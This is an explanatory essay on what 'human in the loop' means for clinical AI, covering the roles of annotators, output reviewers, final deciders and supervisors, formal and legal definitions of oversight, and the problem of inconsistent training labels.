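# What "human in the loop" means in clinical AI: the roles of the human, from annotator to final decider

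## Where the phrase comes from and what medical writers mean by it

"Human in the loop", often shortened to HITL, describes an automated system that a person takes part in running. The label is common in medicine, where hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate patients' risks and draft notes, and where a human's presence usually serves as reassurance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as an approach in which people "actively participate in a system's operation" by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In a hospital, different people may do these jobs.

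Medical writers have used "in the loop" for people in four different roles, all of which can arise with a program that marks suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays). Radiologists first record which old mammograms showed cancer, so that the program can learn from their answers. In the clinic, another radiologist reads each new mammogram alongside the program's marks, and a doctor decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the hospital also lets the program clear the least suspicious images by itself, a team audits those cases afterwards.

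An annotator labels data or grades a model's answers before the system is used on the patient concerned. An output reviewer checks a particular output before anyone uses it. The final decider has the authority to settle what happens to the patient and treats the AI's output as one input among others. A supervisor monitors or audits an AI that acts without a human first approving each case. In the example, the annotators finished their work before the woman's appointment, so they can no longer help her. The radiologist can catch a wrong mark on her image, and the doctor who decides on recall can disregard the program. The audit team may find the error only after her letter has gone out.

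One person can have two roles at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's output on one patient and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who oversee the whole system.

### Three lines of descent

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human's job and the meaning of "loop" differed among these fields.

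The aviation line goes back to control engineering. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), begins it with the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, which studied how systems steer themselves by feedback. Norbert Wiener, the best-known figure in cybernetics, argued that people working with machines need a way to observe what the machine does and act on it. A thermostat has the basic circuit. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting, and an actuator switches the heating, which changes what the sensor measures next. *Humanwashing*, a critique of the loop metaphor by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), identifies a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors as possibly one of the earliest to put a person into such a circuit. In the drawing, a sensor and an actuator can run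 without a human, and an extended circuit lets an operator monitor, operate or reprogram them.

The operator in this tradition is there to prevent harm, but researchers found early that having a person at the controls does not guarantee this. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, leaving the operator least ready when most needed. Charles Billings, writing on aircraft in 1991, described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and so maintains some awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used "out-of-the-loop" performance to mean how poorly operators perform when they have lost track of what the system is doing. Wilson and colleagues observe that Endsley and Kiris mostly meant a loop of information, whereas Sheridan meant a loop of control. The everyday phrase also has the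 informational sense, since a colleague who keeps someone in the loop sends news and does not normally expect a reply. A doctor who receives a copy of every AI alert is in the loop in that sense, while a doctor who must give the order before anything happens is in the loop in Sheridan's sense.

The debate over autonomous weapons shifted the emphasis to permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe the human's job there as authorising consequential actions. The engineering vocabulary carried over, as in the title of N. E. Sharkey's essay *Staying in the loop: Human supervisory control of weapons*, but some of the worries were new. Wilson and colleagues cite L. Eggert's work on "meaningful human control" of lethal systems. She finds problems with the notion concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility, and only some of these involve machine error. The loop here is best understood as the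 chain of decisions that ends in the use of force, with a person at the point where approval is required. A person can hold that authority without being good at spotting the machine's errors. Writers on military, aviation and vehicle systems also took up the variant "human on the loop", for a human who can intervene but does not have to.

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, and the human's role is to teach it. Lazaros and colleagues date an important step to the 1990s, when researchers formalised "active learning", in which the algorithm selects the cases where a human expert's answer would be most useful and the expert supplies those answers. The computer scientist Andreas Holzinger brought the idea to many medical readers in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016). He noted that automatic methods do well with large training sets, but in medicine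 the data may be scarce or the events rare. A doctor can often recognise a pattern without being able to state the rule behind it, and Holzinger wanted algorithms that could draw on that ability during training.

Holzinger set out four ways of building a model. In the first, the algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In the second, supervised learning, humans label the data beforehand. The third mixes labelled and unlabelled data. Only the fourth, which he called the human-in-the-loop approach, has a human expert influence the learning step by step as it happens. In one of his examples, an algorithm sorts patient data into groups. It proposes a grouping, the expert asks it to split one group or merge two others, the algorithm makes a local change in response, and the exchange repeats until the expert is satisfied. Holzinger conceded that there was so far little quantitative evidence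 that such methods worked well, and that experiments with them are hard to replicate because a human expert can't be copied.

Holzinger's boundary is stricter than most later ones. Under his scheme, a radiologist who labels mammograms in advance is part of ordinary supervised learning and is not in the loop. An expert who only checks the results at the end is not in the loop either, since he notes that this can happen even when the learning is fully automatic. A paper he co-wrote, *An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition* (2016), had used the term more loosely a few days earlier. Its section "Human into the loop" argues for making training data easier to create. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) organised its survey of the medical field around four questions, one of which was "Who are the humans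 in the loop?"

Wilson and colleagues accept that interactive learning of Holzinger's kind contains a real loop, but deny that deployed decision systems do. A control circuit sends instructions back to the thing its sensors measure, whereas a decision system takes in information from many places and produces a decision that nobody routinely expects to return to each source. They conclude that the metaphor hides what the human does and permits "humanwashing", their word (after "greenwashing") for describing a system in a way that makes it look safe without explaining how the human makes it so.

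The objection seems right for a single patient's case but too strong for a hospital's use of an AI over time. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as such a control loop, in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risks, decide whether to intervene, and watch what follows. This loop is slower than a pilot's, whose corrections reach the same aircraft during the flight. An audit finding in a screening programme mostly helps the women who are screened later.

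### The life of a clinical AI

To see where each person stands, one has to know the stages through which a clinical AI passes: training, testing, deployment and monitoring.

In training, developers feed examples to a model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the desired answers. The clinicians' guide *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024) explains that in supervised learning every input is paired with an annotation, or label, that gives the desired result. For a mammogram, the label may be "cancer" or "no cancer", or an outline drawn around a tumour. Developers hold back part of the data to compare versions of the model and adjust its settings before they lock it. This step is called tuning or, confusingly, validation.

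In testing, they run the locked model on new cases, preferably from another institution, and score its answers against a reference standard, the answers treated as correct. The standard may be a laboratory result, a later outcome or an expert's reading. Hoebers and colleagues warn that the usual scores assume perfectly correct reference labels, even in tasks where a human expert may be unsure. This assumption can fail badly. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors, the human was wrong and the AI was right. Annotators may therefore affect a model through both the labels used to train it and the labels used to test it.

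Two scores recur throughout the medical literature. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test marks as positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unmarked. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. A program that marks 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it leaves 891 of the 990 healthy women unmarked, its specificity is also 90%. Of the 108 women it marks, 9 have cancer, or one in twelve. A radiologist working with this program has to dismiss 99 false alarms and find the one missed cancer among 892 unmarked images. Developers can shift the balance by changing the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the program marks an image. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms.

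Deployment is the start of use in the clinic. It may begin silently, with the model running on current patients while the hospital logs its outputs without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. Once staff see the outputs, automation bias becomes possible, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. In the example, this bias would lead the radiologist to accept some of the false alarms or to look only briefly at the image with the missed cancer.

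Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the model. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or practice change. Performance figures can be misleading, as Poursoltan and colleagues show with the example of a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. If staff act on its warnings and prevent the harm, the predictions stop matching the outcomes and the model looks less accurate. A supervisor who watches only the accuracy score could then switch the model off even though it is helping patients.

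The common terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop differ in what happens if the human does nothing. Strictly, a human is in the loop when the process produces no decision unless that person acts. A human on the loop can stop or change what the AI does, but the AI proceeds if the human does nothing. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can affect the individual decision. Lazaros and colleagues make a similar distinction between participation that the system requires and monitoring that is optional. Baum and Laux have since turned this distinction into a causal definition, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises as the difference between a "constitutive" and a "corrective" human. Singh and Szajnfarber also describe humans over the loop, who set the system's goals and limits; under it, whose behaviour the AI controls or influences; and along it, who do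 related tasks in parallel with the AI. The terms in, on and out describe a system working on a case, so they have no obvious place for the annotator, whose work ended before the case arose.

### What medical documents mean by it

Current medical writing does not keep to the strict sense of the phrase. Lazaros and colleagues, who reviewed a core set of 134 studies, attribute the large number of terms to the variety of methods and the lack of a standard vocabulary. The same phrase can refer to work at any stage of the AI's life cycle.

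Hoebers and colleagues use "physician-in-the-loop" for what they call "clinical collaboration throughout the AI model development process". Their physician helps define the clinical problem, checks that data and annotations are accurate enough for training, reviews the model's outputs for unexpected faults, helps work out why a model underperforms, and advises on the interface. These tasks go beyond labelling, but like labelling, they all contribute to making a model. A hospital could buy a product built with all of this help and then run it with no clinician looking at its results.

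A dataset description by Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), *Clinicopathological and molecular characteristics of second primary colorectal cancer in cancer survivors*, applies the phrase to work done at an even earlier stage. The dataset holds the records of 77 patients, and a certification table has a row for "Human-in-the-loop (HITL) considerations". According to that entry, human experts did the initial labelling, resolved ambiguities, interpreted laboratory results and carried out the pathological review. Pathologists examined stained tumour sections for the loss of four DNA repair proteins, and a second pathologist looked at the unclear ones. The hospital tests all new colorectal cancers this way, so the pathologists were diagnosing patients and became annotators only when somebody compiled the records for reuse. The same entry also advises users "to validate model outputs with clinical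 experts in HITL applications", so it uses the term for output reviewers too, who would work at another time and probably in another hospital.

Poursoltan and colleagues define the phrase more exactly because they need to know what kind of evidence each arrangement produces. Their human in the loop reviews the AI's outputs and "determines whether and how to use them". A clinician who looks at a deterioration alert before ordering tests fits the definition, and so does one who edits an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message. The researchers use "human" to mean health system staff, not patients. They speak of a human on the loop when the AI starts an action and staff review it later. Their human in the loop is an output reviewer with some of the final decider's power, since the reviewer may discard the output. But the reviewer may be deciding only what to do with an alert or a draft, not how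 to treat the patient.

Several other documents from 2026 come close to this usage. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (2026) requires a qualified professional who can review, modify or override outputs "before they are acted upon". *AIDCare* (2026), on lifestyle support in diabetes, has a "clinician-in-the-loop" who reviews outputs and corrects inappropriate responses. But it also gives that clinician "an appropriate supervisory role", which could mean something looser than checking every message.

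Other papers emphasize who makes the decision. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems where the model sorts cases and highlights regions while "the final decision remains under human control". *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* (2026) links the phrase to clinicians who retain final responsibility for judgment and care. A final decider in this sense need not have inspected the AI's output closely. For example, an oncologist may decide on treatment from a report in which the AI's measurement is one line.

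One review of aortic imaging gives all these jobs to the same physician. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management* (Pasquetti, Pasqui and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that outline the aorta, the body's main artery, on CT scans so that surgeons can plan the repair of a dangerous bulge with a tubular graft. In its human-in-the-loop model, the AI draws the outline and takes the measurements. The physician verifies the result, corrects errors and "retains responsibility for the final decision". Developers can then use the corrections to refine the AI. The physician is therefore an output reviewer, a final decider and an annotator, and each role involves different work. Reviewing the output means looking for errors that may be only a few millimetres but can still affect the size of the graft. The decision to operate depends on much more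 than the outline, so a surgeon could make it well and still miss a measurement error. The corrections benefit future patients, but the AI learns the physician's mistakes from them as well as the physician's knowledge.

At the broadest end, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which is not specifically medical, extends the loop over a system's whole life, from the people who define requirements and train models to "ultimate authorities with override capabilities". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the professional body for people who work with health data and clinical software, has a similar diagram for medicine, undated, with the message "Humans remain responsible". It distinguishes three arrangements: human in the loop, where a person approves before action; human on the loop, where the AI acts and a person supervises and intervenes if needed; and human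 out of the loop, where the AI decides and acts without human review. The diagram also shows four further loops. In the governance loop, people settle the uses, the accountability and the performance standards. The design loop covers users' needs. In the clinical loop, professionals judge whether, when and how an AI output should inform care. In the learning loop, people watch for drift, failures and changes in how staff use the system.

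The output reviewer and the final decider work in the clinical loop, and the supervisor works in the learning loop. The governance and design loops involve managers and designers who may never see a patient's result. AMIA's diagram is the most complete of these accounts, and it separates the kinds of work that the aortic review combines. It also uses "loop" both for the degree of control over a single action (the strip) and for a continuing area of responsibility (the four loops). A hospital could therefore have people working in all four loops and still run an AI at the "out of the loop" end of the strip. One of the diagram's cautions is that a human "check" is not enough.

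## How to tell the roles apart: when the human acts and what happens without them

Suppose a hospital uses a program to draft reports on chest X-rays. The software can hold every draft until a radiologist signs it, or it can send the draft to the ward after an hour unless a radiologist stops it. On a quiet day the two settings look alike, because the radiologist reads the same drafts on the same screen. On a busy night she may not get to a draft, and then the ward gets no report if the software holds drafts, but an unchecked one if it sends them after an hour.

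Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference. They look at what the person's act causes rather than where the person stands on a loop.

### Gate and switch

Baum and Laux define the strict senses of "in" and "on the loop" more exactly by considering every possible run of a process. They call any output a "decision", including a risk score, a recommendation or an order. With a human in the loop, no run can effectively produce a decision without that human's contribution. With a human on the loop, every run produces a decision if left alone, but in at least one possible run the human prevents, changes or overrides it, or alters the process itself. They compare the required contribution to a gate and the power to interrupt to a switch.

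The word "effectively" matters because the program may finish a draft long before the radiologist starts work, but a draft that cannot reach the ward without her signature has no effect until she signs. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if she routinely signs every draft unread. This means a hospital cannot use the definition to judge how carefully she works.

When a person who can stop the program's output watches and decides not to act, the output is the same as it would have been without her. Baum and Laux do not conclude that her watching is worthless. She would have stopped a bad draft. But her contribution is hard to measure, because a log with no interventions could mean that the program made no mistakes or that she missed them all.

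When the reviewer steps in, that one output depends on her. In the records, a report she corrected in time therefore looks much like one that had to wait for her. To tell a gate from a switch, one has to check whether the reports she never touched went out anyway.

Older classifications of automation tend to overlook this point. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale in 2000 that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind. In the X-ray example, the hold corresponds to level 5 and the timer to level 6.

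A switch can act on the output, the AI system, the screen or tools of a person inside the process, that person, or the organisation around them. A head of department who takes an exhausted radiologist off the reporting list is on the loop in this sense, as is an engineer who turns the program off.

### When a supervisor can act

People on the loop differ in when they can exercise control. In synchronous supervision, the human watches the system work and can intervene at once. An anaesthetist watching a machine adjust a sedative, for example, can take over the dosing. In asynchronous supervision, the human periodically reviews what the system did and changes how it will behave from then on. A team might read last week's automatically cleared mammograms and lower the program's threshold. In anticipatory supervision, the human sets limits before the system acts. For instance, a hospital's medicines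 committee might cap the dose that an AI may order without human approval.

Only synchronous supervision can help the patient whose case is in progress. Even a slow review is synchronous if it can change the output before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux give the example of an organisation that releases decisions only after a batch review, which they call synchronous supervision with a delay. The example fits badly with their own rule about sign-offs, because a review that must finish before any decision is released is a gate. It would be a switch only if the batch were released on schedule whether or not anyone had looked at it.

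Anticipatory supervision and design both limit what a system can later do. A limit counts as supervision when a person sets it while the system is in service, sets it for a particular place of use, and can revise it after seeing the results. For example, a dose cap is supervision if the medicines committee reviews it every quarter, but design if the manufacturer fixes it permanently.

This form of control matters most where events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts before a driver could, although a person may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, nobody approves the shock from an implanted defibrillator, but a cardiologist sets the heart rate at which the device will treat and can change that setting after reading its log.

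The scheme covers only systems in use. Baum and Laux distinguish the provider, which develops the system and is responsible for it as long as it stays in service, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital, as deployer, sets up, uses and inspects the system in its own cycle, which falls within the provider's longer period of responsibility. An after-hours audit therefore still counts as supervising a system in use, even though the system is not handling a patient's case at the time.

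The scheme therefore excludes annotators who finish their work before a product's launch. People who label cases after launch are harder to classify. An asynchronous supervisor can trigger retraining, among other measures, so a radiologist who marks last month's missed cancers for the manufacturer is doing an annotator's task as part of supervision.

### Whether the human's judgement is independent

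Two people with the same power to stop an AI may not check it equally well, because one may see the case only as the AI presents it. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension. Human and machine are "complementary" if the human could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. They are "hybrid" if the judgement could not have had the same content without the system.

A radiologist reading a mammogram with an AI's marks on it is an example of complementary work, since she can study the image and the patient's history for herself. In hybrid work, a surgeon might operate with a computer-generated overlay of tissue boundaries and danger zones on her view of the patient. She is in the loop because the operation can't continue unless she acts, but she can't check those boundaries by looking because she can't see them without the system.

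The two dimensions are independent, and people on the loop can also be of either kind. A pharmacist who recalculates automated dose changes from the patient's weight and kidney function judges independently. Baum and Laux contrast this sort of work with that of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system raises alerts by default, and the clinician can reorder priorities or adjust thresholds. Over months of use, however, the model's predictions shape her sense of what a dangerous course looks like. That sense still influences her when she overrides an alert, so she may miss the same patterns of deterioration that the model misses.

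They present the distinction as a matter of degree and leave measuring it to later research. Its weak point is the phrase "in principle", because the test shows whether an independent judgement was possible but not whether the human made one. A radiologist could read the mammogram unaided, for example, but if the marks are on the screen from her first glance, her reading may follow them closely.

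### Approving and overseeing

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They treat this as a demanding form of being on the loop. Approving alone does not make a required approver an overseer, because her click is a step in the process and she can click without exercising judgment.

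A hospital can therefore require a person to sign every report and still have no oversight. A trained person with time, information and a working off switch may protect patients better than a hurried one whose signature the software requires. The same person can both sign reports and oversee the system, though this creates conflicts. Baum and Laux admit that nobody has settled how large a reduction in risk counts as "substantial", since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

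Part of their claim follows from their definition of oversight as external to the process, which excludes the approver's act. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which both of them co-wrote, uses the term more loosely. Its example of real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-generated report for one patient, and it does not specify whether the report would have gone out without her. The practical part of the claim holds under either usage. A signature proves that someone approved, but a hospital that wants to show oversight needs separate evidence of training, time and power to act.

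### How much the human's answers can change

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by how much the human's answers can change the result. They use an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. An ordinary abstract machine follows fixed rules from an input to an output. An oracle machine can also pause at certain steps, write down a question, and continue once an outside source, the oracle, has replaced the question with an answer. The theory doesn't specify how the oracle finds its answers. In the clinical version, the machine is the whole procedure, including the software and the workflow, and the oracle is the clinician.

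Many of the questions a person answers during a procedure have no effect on its output. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a "real query" as one after which the procedure can take different paths and at least two different outputs are still possible. They allow the human to answer any question with an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output. The option to stop does not make a query real, because they do not count the absence of an output as one of the different outputs. They also treat a human intervention as an answer, whether or not the software prompted it.

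To write the definitions compactly, let *x* be the patient's data, *h*(*x*) what the machine computes from them, and *f* the human's response to whatever the machine presents.

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The output is *h*(*x*), or nothing if the human stops the run.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, and the procedure ends with the answer. The output is *f*(*h*(*x*)). Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
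- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, with no limit necessarily fixed in advance, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which lets the machine consult the oracle repeatedly and go on computing in between.

They illustrate this with a route planner. If the planner offers one route, which the driver can only take or ignore, the driver is a trivial monitor. If it offers several and the driver picks one, that is endpoint action. If it keeps asking about the purpose of the journey, the luggage and the deadline, and may end up recommending the train, the interaction is involved.

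In clinical care, for example, a nurse who can let a pump deliver its calculated insulin dose or press stop, but can't enter a different dose, is a trivial monitor. A doctor who chooses one of three suitable antibiotic regimens offered by a program takes an endpoint action. A radiotherapy specialist might ask a planning program to spare more of the bowel, look at the new dose pattern, relax a limit elsewhere and ask again. This is involved interaction because each request changes what the program computes next.

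A setup that asks the clinician a fixed series of questions falls between endpoint action and involved interaction. Twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory be combined into one question with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible answers. The two versions are almost equivalent as computations, but no clinician could choose from a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues use the example to concede that knowing a setup's formal type is not enough to tell whether a person can do the job.

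They favour involved interaction where it is feasible because it gives the human more influence and more chances to notice a fault, and requires the AI to show intermediate steps that a person can understand. However, it also makes the result harder to predict or explain afterwards. If a radiotherapy plan harms a patient after thirty exchanges, it may be impossible to say whether the specialist's requests or the program's responses were to blame. With endpoint action, an investigator can at least compare what the machine presented with what the human chose. They base their preference on reasoning and a few accounts of failed systems, not on an experiment comparing the three types. They also acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people and that many small interactions may hide shallow engagement.

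A workflow diagram is not enough to establish which type a hospital has. A form may ask a doctor for something the computer could work out itself, or a later step may discard the doctor's answer. Both would appear on the diagram as clinician input.

### Two definitions from law

Lawyers have approached the phrase from the perspective of the person affected by the decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This definition includes a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool on a patient. It also includes someone other writers would describe as "on the loop", if that person can intervene in the individual case.

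Their definition doesn't require the human to be good at the job. Crootof and Kaminski had each set a stricter test in earlier work, but here the three lawyers wanted to study what rules actually do, and rules often put a person into an automated process without ensuring that the person can succeed. A definition limited to effective humans would have excluded the cases where the human fails. They also call their definition misleading, because it draws attention to one visible person and away from the people who designed the system, chose its training data or decided to buy it.

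Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use a stricter definition, in which a machine does the initial sorting of cases and a human has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. The human may be able to override the machine, or only to move a case up a queue or give it more resources. They explicitly exclude the people who write the code or supervise the training, because they focus on the machine, the human and the affected person in a given case.

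A human may appear to be in the loop without being in it. For example, a clerk at a vehicle-licensing office may deliver the computer's refusal but have no authority to change it. Humans can also do work that is credited to a machine. The blood-testing company Theranos advertised its machines as able to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, while technicians behind the scenes ran the tests on ordinary equipment bought from competitors. A patient who is told that a doctor was involved, or that a machine did the work, usually has no way to check.

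### One clinician, four answers

For example, a radiologist might receive an AI-written report on a head CT scan, which she must approve or reject without editing it. The report reaches the treating team only if she approves it. If she rejects it, the software does nothing further with it.

For Baum and Laux, a clinician who can only approve or block the AI's report is in the loop, because no report takes effect without her, but approval alone does not make her an overseer. For Chiodo and colleagues, she is a trivial monitor, because the only possible report is the one the AI wrote. They equate trivial monitoring with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. The two formal accounts give her opposite labels because the first depends on whether the output has to wait for her and the second on whether she can change its content.

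Crootof and colleagues would count her as in the loop even if she approved every report without reading it, or if the reports went out by default and she had a few minutes to stop them.

Under the definition of Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, the answer depends on facts that can't be learned from the software. Rejecting a wrong report can change what happens to the patient, so her power to reject could amount to meaningful influence. But if the hospital allows her only ten seconds per report, or managers reproach anyone who rejects more than a few, her position is close to the clerk's and she only appears to be in the loop.

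None of these answers is wrong, and a hospital may need all of them. The gate matters if the hospital is worried about reports going out unseen, but it does little about errors inside otherwise sound reports. If the AI correctly finds a bleed but puts it on the wrong side of the brain, the software doesn't let the radiologist correct the side, even if she notices the mistake. She must either hold back an urgent finding or approve a dangerous error.

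### Where the process begins and ends

All these classifications depend on which process we mean. Suppose the hospital keeps the same approve and reject buttons but now requires a radiologist who rejects the AI's report to write her own. If the process is handling the AI's text, she is still a trivial monitor. If the process is producing a report on this scan, there are now two possible kinds of result, the AI's report and hers, so her choice has become a real query and the arrangement looks like endpoint action.

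The same person can also be a gate for one decision and have a switch for another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a tool that examines head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability. Radiologists or emergency clinicians interpret the images and make the urgent decisions, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for drift. Suppose the tool also moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and the radiologist reading a scan must sign the report. She has a switch over the queue, because the scan moves up unless she moves it back. She is a gate for the report, because it can't be released until she signs it. She may be neither for the decision to operate, if the surgeon can act on his own reading of the images and no one has given her a say.

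A person's role in a system depends on which task is considered and how that task is defined. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a lift without an operator is fully automatic if its task is to travel to the selected floor, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still makes most of the decisions.

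If we draw the boundary of the process around training, even an annotator could be called a gate. In Holzinger's interactive learning, for example, an expert guides an algorithm as it sorts patient data, and the training requires the expert's answers. But later diagnoses would not have to wait for the expert, and Baum and Laux apply their terms only to systems in use.

The choice of boundary can serve the interests of whoever makes it. A manufacturer that treats the whole course of a patient's care as the process can truthfully say that a doctor is in the loop of almost any product, because some doctor must act eventually. Too narrow a boundary also misleads. Crootof and colleagues warn that regulators who look only at the last step may miss an earlier automated step that largely determined the result. A claim that a human is in the loop is therefore incomplete unless the person making it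 specifies which process they mean and where it starts and ends.

### What the human is there for

Knowing when a human acts and what power they have does not explain why they were included at that point. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, without claiming the list is exhaustive. The purposes often overlap, and some have nothing to do with making better decisions.

Correction is the most familiar purpose. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues recount a case, from work by Rich Caruana and others, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Such patients had done well in the past because doctors gave them much better care. A clinician who knows this can disregard the rating and treat the patient as high risk. A clinician can also adjust a sound general estimate for an unusual patient. For example, a program might calculate a treatment's risk on the assumption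 that blood transfusions are available, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Correction can also counter bias, as when a dermatologist distrusts a reassuring result on dark skin because the training images showed mostly light skin.

Human correction may help a lot but still leave many errors. Crootof and colleagues cite a computer system in Michigan that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those with a human reviewer. The reviewers may not have caused the whole difference, since the two groups of cases may not have been alike.

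A human who serves a resilience purpose takes over when the system breaks down. If an early-warning model stops working, nurses must be able to go back to judging from their own observations which patients need help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this handover and notes that the human must be aware enough of the situation to take over safely. A nurse who has not followed the patients while the model was running may be slow to step in.

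A human serves a justificatory purpose by giving reasons for a decision. For example, a transplant physician might explain to a patient why an algorithm ranked him below others on the waiting list. To do this, she needs to understand how the algorithm produced the ranking, but she doesn't need the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues observe that without this understanding, her explanation is little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation.

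The dignitary purpose concerns respect for the person the decision affects. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a family's distress in 2019 after a doctor, speaking by video on a hospital robot's screen, told a patient that he did not have long to live. The family objected to how the news was delivered, so neither a more accurate prognosis nor a doctor's approval from another room would have answered their objection.

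Sometimes a human is in the loop so that someone is accountable for the outcome. Software that recommends a treatment may come with a statement that it only informs the physician, who keeps the authority and the moral and legal responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept this as legitimate if the physician has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. They call a person who takes the blame without any of these a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang.

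Some humans serve a stand-in purpose: they are included mainly to show that something has been done about the risks of automation. For example, a hospital might add a box marked "reviewed by a clinician" to every AI summary without deciding what the clinician should look for. Others serve a friction purpose, which is to slow the system down. If a pharmacist must confirm each AI-generated order for a high-risk drug, the pharmacist may reconsider the order, and the extra step limits how many orders can go out in an hour.

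The "warm body" purpose is to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, prefers to speak of "augmented" intelligence that assists people. They do not show that protecting jobs was the motive, and an association worried about errors could use the same wording. More broadly, they argue that protecting jobs and reducing errors are often offered together as reasons for keeping a human in the loop, but lead to different policies. If the aim is fewer errors, a better algorithm might achieve it without the extra human.

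A human who serves an interface purpose helps people and the system exchange information. For example, a physician may turn a patient's vague account of "funny turns" into medical terms that a diagnostic program can process. Crootof and colleagues consider this a borderline case because the person may only enter data or pass on results, without taking part in the decision.

The power a human needs depends on why they are in the loop. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, needs only to be present. A radiologist who can approve or reject a report but not edit it is well placed to add friction and take the blame, but she can respond to an error only by withholding the whole report. A hospital that wants her to fix errors needs software that lets her edit the report, even if she catches every error.

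### The questions for each role

When a hospital or a manufacturer describes someone as "in the loop", four questions about that person's role in a named process need answers.

- When does the person act: before the system is in use, before an output takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards?
- If the person does nothing, does the process wait or go ahead?
- What can the person change: a word in the output, the whole output, the patient's treatment, or only how the system handles later patients?
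- For what purpose is the person there, and does the arrangement give the power, time and information which that purpose requires?

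## People who label training data and grade model answers

Developers use an annotator's labels to train and test a model, so the labels can influence the model's output for every later patient. This gives the annotator influence over more patients than a clinician who checks outputs one at a time, although the annotator cannot step in when the model makes an error about a patient.

### From choosing cases to fixing the answer

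The work begins with choosing cases. Because a model learns only from the cases it receives, Hoebers and colleagues advise developers to write detailed inclusion and exclusion criteria and to look for groups of patients whose data or annotations are systematically worse. Exclusions can also make a task look easier than it is. Liu and colleagues identified 82 patients for their colorectal cancer dataset and excluded five, two of them because nobody could determine the result of the dataset's central tumour test. The 77 published records are complete, but they leave out the patients with unclear test results that hospitals see in practice.

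Developers then write instructions that say what each label means. For chest X-rays, for instance, annotators need to know whether "possible pneumonia" counts as pneumonia. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists four sources of inconsistency: poor data or unclear guidelines, too little expertise, slips, and differences of judgement. It cites a study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in written X-ray reports and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The researchers who ran that study concluded that medical training alone was not enough to make annotators agree.

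Ideally, at least two people should label each case without seeing each other's answers, because a single label doesn't show whether the case was easy or hard.

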